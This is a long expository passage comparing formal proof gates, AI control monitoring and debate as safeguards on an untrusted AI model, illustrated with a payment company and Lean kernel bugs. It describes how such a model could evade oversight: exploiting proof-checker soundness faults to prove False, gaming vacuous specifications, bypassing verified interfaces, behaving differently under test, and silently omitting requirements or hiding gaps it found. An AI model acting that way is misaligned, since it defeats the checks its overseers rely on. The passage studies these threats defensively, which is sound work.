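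The other description, the implementation, follows the actual program, which may store things differently. Suppose it keeps the remaining allowance M, starting at 10,000, and pays a refund if n ≤ M. The two descriptions correspond when T + M = 10,000. The implementation "refines" the abstract machine if three conditions hold:

- **R1:** The starting states correspond. Here, 0 + 10,000 = 10,000.
- **R2:** Whenever the implementation takes a step from a corresponding state, the abstract machine can take a matching step. The action must be the same, and the events and the new states must correspond. Here, n ≤ M is the same test as T + n ≤ 10,000. After a payment, T has risen by n and M has fallen by n, so they still add up to 10,000.
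- **R3:** If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching step of the implementation obeys the real policy. Here, both steps pay the same amount to the same account.

The soundness theorem requires that the abstract machine obeys its policy for every sequence of actions and that the implementation refines the abstract machine. If both conditions hold, the implementation obeys the real policy at every step, whatever the oracle does. The oracle can be any rule that chooses the next action based on the history so far, so the theorem covers a model that issues legitimate refunds for a year and then acts against the company.

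The proof follows a run of the implementation from the beginning. R1 guarantees that the abstract machine starts in a corresponding state. R2 guarantees that it can match each step of the implementation and end in a corresponding state again, ready to match the next step. This gives a run of the abstract machine with exactly the same actions, which is safe because the abstract machine is safe for all sequences of actions. R3 guarantees that when a step of the abstract machine is safe, the matching step of the implementation is safe too. The proof doesn't depend on why the oracle chose an action, so nobody has to trust the oracle.

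The theorem is easy to prove, but its conditions are hard to meet for real software. Moon and Varshney met them for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, with an interface that allows four kinds of action. Their policy lets the model read files only from paths that begin with a given folder, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. AI models wrote the specification and proof in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and Dafny then compiled the verified program into Python. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times, on two workflows, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking each path through the program took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

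This is a real result about working code, but the case is easy because all three rules are simple tests on a path, a name or a counter. The first rule checks only the text of a path, not what the operating system does with it. Moon and Varshney say they have not yet shown that the method works on frameworks with dozens of kinds of action. The interface also limits what a proof can achieve. If the permitted actions include running any command the model chooses, a proof that the framework runs only permitted actions gives very little protection.

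### The assumption about external effects

The theorem covers only events in the formal description. To apply it to a running system, the company must assume what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that every external effect available to the model passes through the verified interface and appears in the description as an event. If the refund agent's server offers any other route to the bank, the $10,000 limit applies only to the verified route. Faults in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware could also let payments bypass the limit.

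The proof cannot establish this assumption, so the company has to secure it another way, such as with a sandbox that cuts off all other access. Sandboxes usually rely on testing and review. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that gave ordinary programs excessive privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend using both layers, because a sandbox can limit the damage when the verified layer has a gap, while the verified layer enforces rules that a sandbox cannot express. Ciliberto and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, because an Airlock protects only what the model cannot reach another way.

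### Which threats remain

If these assumptions hold, the company no longer needs to know the model's goals, how its developers trained it or how capable it is. A sound gate also rejects every bad submission, however many the model makes. Under control with a catch rate of 60%, by contrast, a model that made three independent attempts had a 78% chance of getting at least one bad change through. Behaving differently when it detects signs of a test doesn't help the model either, because the gate never relies on past behaviour.

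The model's ability still matters in one way, because a more capable model is better at finding faults in the gate. The checker may contain a bug, the specification may omit something the company cares about, or an effect may bypass the interface. The gate can limit what the refund agent pays, but it can't check whether the agent's messages to customers are true.

The model can also do harm without breaking the rules. A refund agent that sent $10,000 to accomplices every day would stay within its limit but cost the company $3.65 million a year.

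## Which components each scheme has to trust

A proof gate keeps bad transfer functions out only if the gate itself works. A safety claim's trusted computing base is the set of components in which a fault could make the claim false, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust them. The untrusted model is outside a proof gate's base, and so is any program that helps the model look for proofs.

### The parts of a proof checker

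Suppose the company uses Lean, an open-source programming language and proof assistant. When the model submits a file, a large part of Lean called the elaborator translates the file's notation and shortcuts into a minimal formal language. The kernel then checks the translated proof step by step. The file may also contain tactics, which are programs that construct proofs. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean's users rely on, explains that nobody has to trust a tactic, however complicated, because its output must still be a proof in the kernel's language.

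The kernel is small, but it depends on several other things, the first of which is Lean's logic. If that logic were inconsistent, even a correct kernel would accept a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent when extended with certain very large infinite sets. Few mathematicians worry that this extended theory is inconsistent.

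Lean's official kernel, which is written in C++, also needs a runtime to manage its memory, an operating system and a processor. For very large whole numbers it relies on an arithmetic library, usually GMP. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases, so Lean's build has rejected them by default since September 2026.

If the company wants to run the transfer function as well as prove things about it, it must also trust a compiler to turn the function into machine code that does what the proof assumed. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a compression program with a correctness proof in Lean. The test used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In 105 million runs, according to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the program's own code had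 no memory errors. But the fuzzing did find a buffer overflow, a write beyond the memory set aside for it, in the Lean runtime that the program runs on.

### What Comparator checks

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The company applies the same rule to its untrusted model.

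The check marks in Lean's editor are enough for a proof written in good faith, but not for a malicious one, because a Lean file is also a program whose tactics can run any code while Lean builds it. They could insert a theorem that the kernel never checked, change the notation so that a theorem no longer means what it appears to mean, or take over the computer. Once the computer is compromised, further checks on it would be of little use.

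Lean's developers therefore provide a tool called Comparator. The company first writes a challenge file, which contains the specification as a theorem with its proof left blank. The model returns a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the solution inside a sandbox, exports the result as plain data, and uses only that data from then on. It checks that the theorem in the solution matches the one in the challenge, including every definition that the theorem uses. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Without this check, the model could declare as an axiom that its function is correct. Finally, Comparator passes the proof to the kernel, or to several kernels by different developers.

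The tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, lists six assumptions:

- The company controls or trusts the challenge file, everything that the file imports and the build settings.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution or another suspicious file on the machine, since this could have altered the challenge.
- The sandbox and export programs are in place.
- The sandbox works, and the solution cannot break out of it.
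- The kernel is correct or, if Comparator also runs a second kernel called nanoda, at least one of the two is.
- Comparator is not running with administrator privileges.

*Validating a Lean Proof* adds that Comparator's code must be correct, the logic must be sound, and the people who wrote the challenge must not have made a mistake in it.

Most of these assumptions concern the company's own computers and files, and an engineer can check them before the model submits anything. But the sandbox and the kernel have to process whatever the model sends, so an adversary will probably look for weaknesses there first.

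### The faults that AI found in 2026

In July, Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process could use the fault to make the kernel accept a proof of False. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, according to the release notes for the fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Comparator's users were safe because Comparator runs the kernel on exported data, away from any program in the submission.

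The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes a longer series of kernel repairs in August. Exporting did not stop two of the faults from affecting Comparator users, unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda. One of the two had allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and the developers, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, said they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

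Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more routes to a proof of False. All three required deliberately constructed input, so they would hardly ever affect an honest user. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains how the developers closed them in September:

| What failed | How other checkers fared | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel's store of earlier comparisons, which could make one answer depend on which questions came before it | nanoda and a new checker caught both of the exploits that an OpenAI agent built | A simpler store that keeps a separate answer for each pair of expressions |
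| A kernel test that answered "no" in cases where it should have rejected the input | nanoda accepted the false proof too; the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, does not have the fault | The test now rejects such input |
| The runtime's count of references to an object in memory, which could overflow | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected | The runtime now freezes an object whose count overflows |

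The developers also added precautions that weren't needed to block any known exploit. For example, the kernel now checks certain rules it generates, which it previously accepted without checking.

Another fault lay outside the kernel. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits were reviewing code with GPT-5.6 when they noticed that the compiled version of a function for cutting up text could give a different answer from its logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how they used this disagreement to write a very short "proof" of the theorem. Lean's editor showed its usual check marks, but the proof relied on running compiled code and accepting the answer, which Lean records as an extra axiom. Listing the axioms would have revealed it, and Comparator rejects axioms that are not on its permitted list. The developers merged a fix for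 the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

Like Lean, the proof assistant Rocq has had a flaw in its kernel, which Red Hat (2026) recorded in August. The flaw was in the guard checker, which is supposed to reject recursive definitions that might never finish, and it too allowed a proof of False.

These findings weaken the case for relying on any single kernel. If OpenAI's models could find faults in Lean's kernel, an equally capable untrusted model could too, and it could not be counted on to report them. A model might even learn to exploit such faults by accident. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet on whether models will exploit Lean's faults during training. One bettor, Max, expects they will, because training with rewards regularly produces models that cheat. He adds that it is unclear whether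 OpenAI was deliberately looking for all the faults it reported.

A kernel fault is also more serious than an ordinary monitor error. A monitor that misses 40% of bad changes still catches the other 60%, but a single kernel fault that lets the model prove False can leave the gate unable to block any bad function. From False, the model can derive anything, including the correctness of the transfer function that credits the receiver without debiting the payer.

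### Why several kernels are better than one

Let F₁ be the set of false proofs that the first kernel would accept and F₂ the set that the second would accept. If the company requires both to accept, a false proof gets through only if it lies in both sets:

F₁ ∩ F₂

*Trust* compares the kernels to circles in a Venn diagram, each containing the proofs that kernel accepts. The user needs to trust only that the region where all the circles overlap contains no false proofs. Adding a third kernel can make this region smaller but never larger.

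The overlap may be small because the kernels differ. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, says that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another written in a different programming language. That is a reasonable expectation, but the second fault in the table was in both Lean's C++ kernel and nanoda, which is written in Rust.

The company could rely less on luck by using a checker that has been proved correct. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean so that people can prove theorems about it. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and its correctness proof is still partial, but the work on it has already exposed one soundness bug.

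Lean now also comes with two fully verified checkers, con-leche and con-ron. Each has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. This covers possible flaws in Lean's logic as well as bugs in the checker's code, but not the tools that compile and run the checker. Con-leche is written in Lean and depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, while con-ron is written in Rust and depends on a Rust compiler. Running both protects the company against a fault in either set of tools.

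### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could check by reading, so mathematicians were in much the same position as the payment company.

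The Lean and Mathlib communities finished the essential checks within a day, and their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and explained why. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where number theorists had already examined it. The communities put it in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in that file.

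Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines and obtained the same exported proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine without a network connection also matched it byte for byte. The kernels then checked this export, which contains data for them to read but no code to run, so no malicious program in the 17 million lines could have interfered with the check.

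Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published a log of the checks he ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The proof's export is 61.6 gigabytes. The checker Nanoda accepted all of it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted its 1,468,418 declarations (the definitions, theorems and other entries that make up a Lean library) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean4lean and Lean's official kernel each accepted all 175,187 of the proof's compiled files, one file at a time. Sutherland also started the official kernel on the complete export, but it can use only one thread and was still running on 22 November.

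Some of the checkers initially failed to accept the proof, which was a failure of completeness rather than soundness. Five of the files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps, and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the export because they did not support one kind of definition in it, but a newer version of con-leche did support it.

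The checks were also quick. The fastest took about three minutes for a 17-million-line proof, and a proof about the transfer function might need a few dozen lines. A company can therefore run every kernel it can find.

### What takes the kernel's place in control and debate

Control and debate also need something to decide which work is acceptable, a standard to decide by, and limits on what the model can do in the meantime:

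| Role | Proof gate | AI control | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides what passes | Kernels | Trusted model and human auditors | Judge |
| Sets the standard | Specification in the challenge file | Auditors' judgement of what is harmful | The question and the rules |
| Limits what the model can do | Sandbox and verified interfaces | Access restrictions | Limits on what the debaters can see and send |
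| Gives reason to rely on the decision | Correctness proofs and agreement between kernels | Tests in which people play the adversary | A training run meant to bring the debaters close to equilibrium |

All three schemes need working computers and people who set the scheme up properly, so a comparison has to look at what else each one must trust.

The components that control and debate have to trust may include an untrusted model. In control, this is the copy that does the untrusted monitoring, and in debate, it is the debater that should expose the other's errors. The table includes the training run because training is supposed to give that debater an incentive to expose them.

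The part of a proof gate that makes the decision can be very small. The checker for proof-carrying code described earlier had fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code, which one engineer could read in a few days. Nobody can read a trusted model like this, or a debate's judge if it is a model, because a model's behaviour depends on a vast number of parameters that mean nothing individually.

The specification, however, may be much larger than the kernel. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis fits on a line or two, but it depends on other definitions, which depend on others. The challenge file and the parts of Mathlib it depends on came to 51,692 declarations when con-leche compared the statements. Mathematicians had been using Mathlib for years before Alpöge's proof, whereas a specification that a company writes for its own payment system will have no such history of use.

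**Testing and proof.** A kernel has a precisely defined job, to accept only valid proofs, so somebody could prove that con-leche does it. Nobody knows how to define "recognises sabotage" as precisely, so nobody can prove that a trusted model or an auditor does it. The company can only estimate their catch rate by testing them.

Some parts of control can be proved correct. Its access restrictions are ordinary software, and Moon and Varshney's method could show that an agent cannot exceed its refund limit. Debate is also only partly provable, since theorists can prove results about the rules but not about the debaters that training produces. Researchers can test a judge on questions whose answers they already know, but the judge may do worse on the harder questions that the company wanted debated.

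**Detecting and repairing a failure.** If the gate accepts a false proof, the proof file remains, and anyone can check it with another kernel. If that kernel rejects it, the developers can trace the disagreement to a particular step. A proof of False is even clearer evidence of a kernel bug, because no correct kernel could accept it. Once the developers have fixed the kernel, the company can recheck every proof it has accepted, probably overnight.

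A bad change that a monitor misses looks like every other change that passed. A company that keeps records can review them later with a better monitor, much as OpenAI replayed old environments with its new safeguards. But the new monitor's verdict is another estimate, and people may disagree about whether a suspicious piece of code is sabotage or a mistake. Repairs are also less certain, because retraining a monitor to recognise one method of sabotage may make it worse at recognising another, so the company has to measure the monitor's catch rate again. Auditors can learn from a case they missed, but only if someone tells them about it.

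A judge persuaded of something false feels as confident as one persuaded of something true. The company may learn of the error only when the transfer function fails, and it then has to work out whether the judge, the rules or the debaters' training caused the error. Fixing the training may require another training run.

Repairing a faulty kernel won't recover money that has already left the company, so the company needs to catch the fault before it installs the code. Using several kernels gives it a better warning than AI control or debate can. Kernels seldom disagree about an honest proof unless one of them lacks a feature or reaches a limit, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis, and the error message usually makes this clear. If one kernel accepts a proof and another finds an invalid step, at least one of them is wrong. The company should then hold the code and have an engineer find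 out which, because the model may have been looking for such a fault.

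## When the proven statement is not the intended one

Suppose every kernel accepts the model's proof, and Comparator confirms that the theorem matches the one in the challenge file. The transfer function may still wrongly take money from the company's customers if the theorem is not what the company meant. The theorem may be vacuous, meaning it is true whatever the function does. It may also require less than the company intended, or describe a payment system that differs from the real one.

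### Premises that are never true

Specifications often have the form "if P, then Q". The precondition P describes the situations the function has to handle, and Q describes what must happen in them. The statement is false only when P is true and Q is false, so if P can never be true, the statement holds for any Q.

Say one engineer writes into P that every account contains at least $1. Another adds that the holding account, where the company keeps payments in progress, is empty before each transfer. Each rule looks sensible, but the holding account is itself an account, so its balance h has to satisfy both h ≥ 1 and h = 0. The model can now "prove" that its dishonest function is correct:

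1. Assume P, as a proof of "if P, then Q" may always do.
2. P includes h ≥ 1 and h = 0, so 0 ≥ 1, which is false.
3. Anything follows from a false statement, so Q follows.

The proof doesn't depend on the code. Every kernel correctly accepts it, because each step is valid and none uses a forbidden axiom.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found this mistake in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. One problem concerned the smallest period N of a pattern. An early formal version assumed that no number below N was a period, but Lean could easily prove that some smaller number was (presumably zero, since shifting a pattern by zero places changes nothing). The premises contradicted each other, so a prover could solve the problem without doing any combinatorics.

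*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests for such cases by replacing Q with a meaningless symbol and rerunning the same proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on Q, most likely because the premises contradict each other. The project added this test after a statement about the zeros of certain integrals passed an earlier check. The statement's translation back into ordinary language looked faithful, but its premises could not all be true.

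The payment company can also write down a few ordinary transfers, with actual balances and amounts, and check that each satisfies P. One transfer that satisfies P is enough to rule out a contradiction. The engineers should choose several themselves, because a precondition that only zero-dollar transfers satisfy would be nearly as useless as a contradictory one.

*zk.golf* (Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen, 2026) announced a contest, run by the security company zkSecurity, for the most efficient zero-knowledge circuits. A zero-knowledge circuit is a set of equations with which someone can prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. Contestants could let AI models write the circuits, as long as each came with Lean proofs of soundness (nobody can use the circuit to prove anything false) and completeness (anyone who did the calculation correctly can use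 the circuit to prove it). If the organisers had required only soundness, the winner would have been a circuit whose single equation is 1 = 0. That circuit is sound because nobody can satisfy the equation, but for the same reason nobody can use it to prove anything true.

Completeness rules out that circuit, but both proofs in zkSecurity's framework take the circuit's stated assumptions about its inputs as premises. If no input can meet those assumptions, both theorems are vacuously true and even the useless circuit passes. A brief news item, *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, reports that QED Audit took over the leaderboard in roughly this way. The item's author was unsure of this explanation, and it is unclear how a contestant could have made the assumptions false, since the organisers had written them.

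A false axiom would do the same damage to every theorem that depends on it. The Ethereum Foundation therefore reviewed the code of sp1-lean, a project that verifies similar circuits, to separate what its developers assumed from what they proved. It found four explicit axioms.

### Statements that require too little

Suppose the company tightens the transfer function's specification so that a function that never moves money no longer passes. If A ≥ n, the payer must end with A − n and the receiver with B + n, and otherwise no balance may change. A function can meet this specification and still leak customers' private information. For example, it might pause for a millisecond whenever the receiver's balance is above $10,000. The final balances are still correct, so the proof succeeds, but anyone who sends that account a dollar and times the confirmation learns something about its owner's wealth.

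The specification permits the leak because it relates the balances before a transfer to the balances after it, and the time taken appears in neither. To forbid it, the company needs a requirement that compares two runs. For any starting states s₁ and s₂ that differ only in the receiver's balance, the function must take equally long:

time(s₁) = time(s₂)

This is easy to write once somebody has thought of it, but the company also has to think of other ways the balance might leak, such as through an error message or a log file.

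Mathematicians have run into the same difficulty. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a conjecture of Paul Erdős known as problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion on a forum for Lean users, Buzzard first asked for an expert to confirm that the formal statement was right (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025). Terence Tao explains in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* that Erdős himself had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found the easy proof. Because the omission was in Erdős's own wording, even a perfect translation into Lean would have kept it.

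OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, has also led to a dispute over what its theorem states. OpenAI described its result as a proof that the theory exists, which is part of a Clay Institute Millennium Prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the released Lean code establishes only "weak existence", which the official problem description excludes unless further techniques establish other properties. Lean's kernel cannot settle this dispute because it checks only whether a proof establishes the statement it is given.

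### How often formal statements go wrong

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, audited the proofs that the developers of three AI provers had released. Their audit has four checks:

- An axiom check asks the kernel which axioms each proof depends on.
- A second check looks for banned tactics.
- A probe tries to refute the statement.
- An alignment score estimates how well the formal statement matches the original problem.

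All 635 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover passed the kernel-level audit if the auditors trusted Lean's compiler. Without that trust, all 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs still passed. The other eleven relied on running compiled code and accepting its output, much like the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The statements did worse, with the alignment score marking 15.2% of those in DeepSeek's test set as mismatched. The score is only an estimate, because it comes from a language model that compares texts. It came within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts had found, but the two methods could still disagree about which statements are bad. The third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, had no proofs to audit for the benchmark, because its release contained the problem statements with the placeholder "sorry" in place of each proof.

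Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable demonstration of the fault. Many warnings concerned Lean's arithmetic conventions. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting a natural number from a smaller one, so 2 − 3 = 0. If the payment company's engineers used natural numbers and forgot the condition A ≥ n, their specification would require that when a payer with $5 sends $100, the payer ends with $0 and the receiver gains the full $100.

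Some faulty statements are false, so in a proof gate they block good work but don't admit bad work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two AI provers had solved none of them before the corrections, and afterwards one solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements are dangerous because they can admit bad work. They were also easier for provers, whose success rates fell when researchers repaired the weakened statements in one collection.

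Automatic checks find few unfaithful statements, meaning those that don't say what was intended. *ProofPatch* (2026) ran probes for contradictory premises, counterexamples and unnecessary hypotheses on statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Under the strict criterion, 45 of the 47 flagged statements were faulty. But the probes found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were consistent and true but about the wrong thing, and a reader could discover this only by comparing them with the original text.

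### Proofs about the wrong world

Even the tightened specification describes a payment system that finishes each transfer before starting the next. A real database may run two at once. Suppose a customer with $100 sends $100 to each of two friends at the same moment. Both transfers read the balance as $100, so both go through and set it to zero. The friends receive $200 in total, so the system has created $100, although the proof about single transfers is still valid.

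The timing requirement has a similar weakness. A proof might represent time as the number of instructions, but a processor fetches recently used data faster than other data, so two runs with the same number of instructions can take different times.

In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on proofs of this kind. Their AI system learned the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them, wrote the rules in Lean and proved theorems about them. The researchers built two levels that took at least 19 and 36 units to win, and set the player's budgets one unit lower, at 18 and 35. In all six runs, the system produced a valid Lean proof that nobody could win within the budget.

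The levels were impossible, but two of the proofs overstated the minimum cost because the system had learned a rule wrongly. In one run, it had missed a way of collecting fuel and proved a minimum of 20 instead of 19. In the other, it attributed a failed shot to limited range when terrain was the cause, and proved a minimum of 47 when the true figure, by the system's way of counting costs, was 37. Anyone relying on that proof might have allowed a player 40 units, believing that winning was impossible.

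When told only that it was possible to win with less, the system found both errors and proved the correct minimums. Such mistakes do little harm in a game, but the payment company might not learn of one until a thief exploits it.

### Which properties can be stated

"No unauthorised payment" is a property of actions and states. The company can require that every payment in its records match a previously unused approval that has the same payer, receiver and amount and is signed with the payer's digital key. A program can check whether any set of records meets this requirement, and the model can try to prove that all future records will.

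Nobody has a comparable definition of truthful advice. Whether "this loan would suit you" is true depends on the customer's plans, on future interest rates and on what a reasonable person would take "suit" to mean. For such properties, the company can state only fragments:

| What the company wants | What it can state | What the statement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised payments | Each payment matches one unused, signed approval | Whether a thief stole the key or tricked the payer |
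| Private balances | The number of instructions does not depend on the receiver's balance | Differences in speed that the hardware causes |
| Truthful advice | Every fee that the advice mentions equals the fee in the database | False claims about anything else, and misleading omissions |
| A good research plan | The plan stays within its budget and names a test for each hypothesis | Whether the hypotheses are worth testing |

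In the first two rows, engineers can identify what the proven statement omits and guard against it separately. In the last two, the statement omits most of what the company wanted. For example, a model could write a research plan that meets every formal requirement but still wastes a year of the company's time.

### Whether guaranteed safe AI is feasible

Critics of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework think most important safety properties belong in the lower half of such a table. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, quotes several of them. Andrew Dickson argues that any guarantee will concern a severely simplified picture of the world. Engineers could guarantee that the Perseverance Mars mission's landing software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the craft would land. Dickson also doubts that formal methods can guarantee the safety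 of a DNA synthesiser or a drone, and concludes that they are even less likely to prevent people from losing control of AI. Tom Dietterich objects that proving safety in an open world would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty, which is impossible.

The defence concedes much of this. It describes natural language as too open for a formal definition of a safe chatbot, and predicts difficulty wherever the outcome depends on what individual people do. It proposes narrower uses, such as electrical grids, supply chains and critical software, and argues that many narrow guarantees could together cover a lot.

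Within such a domain, a world model can be conservative. It need not predict an exact temperature if it can correctly bound the temperature below 50 degrees. For DNA synthesis, the proposed defence would compare every protein of a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and flag any sequence that might help the virus enter. This avoids simulating a whole body, but it would also flag useful drugs and gene therapies. The defence would therefore look for an antibody that neutralises each flagged protein, and refuse to make a sequence only if no such antibody can be found. Refusing a useful sequence would reduce completeness, which a laboratory might accept. The guarantee would still be no broader than its specification, which doesn't cover a virus that attacks crops.

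The defence would also check the world model while the system runs. A monitor compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a cautious backup system if they diverge. In a related design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next few steps, which is easier than proving that a plan is safe for a year. Relying on a backup suits a grid in which a fault develops slowly and the backup can restore the supply. It is less suitable for the payment company, because the first divergence may be a payment that nobody can reverse, and an adversary would try to cause such a payment.

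Pan and colleagues found some evidence that explicit assumptions are also easier to correct, as the framework's proponents argue. They planted a false rule in a model of one game level and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find an event in the game that contradicted the model. Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts, and in 29 of 42 when also given a list of the rules that the proof used.

The critics seem right about open-ended work, and the defence mostly agrees. For grids, laboratories and drones, the dispute depends largely on how quickly people can build accurate models and specifications. The defence expects AI to speed this up by drafting them and finding their surprising consequences. Dickson replies that AI is better at proving than at modelling and specifying, and that its help will come too late if those tasks require superintelligence.

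### When an untrusted model helps with the specification

AI systems can already translate precise mathematics into formal statements well. In *M2F* (2026), a human expert checked the AI-written formal versions of textbook theorems that the project used as proof targets, and did not have to edit any of them. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) still calls writing a faithful statement the bottleneck and proving it the more tractable part. A textbook provides exact wording to compare with the formal statement, whereas the payment company may have only a general wish that customers' money be safe.

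Skill is also the wrong measure for an untrusted helper. A helper that drafts 1,000 good requirements and deliberately leaves out the one about timing has a very low error rate, but it may later submit a function that exploits the gap.

Other models can review the draft. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 writes a formal statement, and a separate run translates it back into ordinary language without seeing the original text. Three GPT-5.5 jurors and three Opus 4.8 jurors then compare the translation with the original and look for vacuous premises and trivial solutions. A statement passes only if at least two jurors from each family approve it on both counts. This should catch many honest mistakes. But if GPT-5.5 were an adversary, the company would depend on the Opus jurors and on a back-translation written by GPT-5.5. The comparison also can't reveal a requirement that the original text omits.

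People therefore have to read the specification, which is less work than reading the proofs but needs more expertise. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that the statements people must read made up 0.263% of a published collection of machine-generated Lean proofs, but that these statements relied on 218 local definitions. For one result, a specialist who also reads Lean fluently would need days to judge whether they matched the intended mathematics.

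The company can reduce this work by sorting the helper's suggestions by their logical effect. Suppose the helper adds a requirement T, making the specification "if P, then Q and T". Any function that meets the new version also meets the old one, so the addition cannot let through a bad function that the old one would have blocked. At worst, it blocks good ones. Suppose the helper instead adds a precondition R, making the specification "if P and R, then Q". Every function that met the old version still meets this one, but some worse functions may meet it too. The company can therefore accept new requirements fairly freely, but its engineers should examine every new precondition and every changed definition. Similarly, under the audit instructions in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), a statement is unfaithful if it has extra hypotheses, changed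 quantifiers or a weakened conclusion.

An untrusted helper can also safely look for gaps in the specification. If it presents a function that meets the specification but leaks balances, the engineers can run the function in isolation, measure the leak and add the missing requirement without trusting the helper. They learn very little if it reports no gaps, because it may have noticed the timing leak and kept quiet.

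## How debate is designed to make honesty win

The payment company cannot use a proof gate to check whether a loan would suit a customer, because nobody can write the specification. An experienced adviser could often judge this, but not if the answer rested on thousands of pages of analysis. Debate is meant to extend human judgement to answers of that size. Two models argue until their disagreement narrows to one small claim, and a person judges only that claim.

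### The original game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater can gain only what the other loses.

"AI safety via debate" uses the choice of a holiday as an example. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debate therefore continues until one debater has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway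 through, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska.

This strictness keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is a tree of arguments, objections and replies that is far too large to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path through that tree. If both debaters always make their best move, the end of the path shows which answer the whole tree supports. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate their moves but can still see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

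Debate rewards honesty only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. If it does, they hope that training models against each other will make them honest. Whether training has this effect is a separate question from whether honesty wins when both models play well.

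In their plan, debate is mainly a training method, and after training the model can answer questions without a debate. This is risky with an untrusted model, because it might argue honestly in debates and answer dishonestly when nobody will object. The payment company would do better to hold a debate, with a real judge, about any answer that could cause serious harm.

### Why a weak judge can settle hard questions

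Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a theorem in which a simple program replaces the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, it can answer only fairly easy questions. With one helpful model, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

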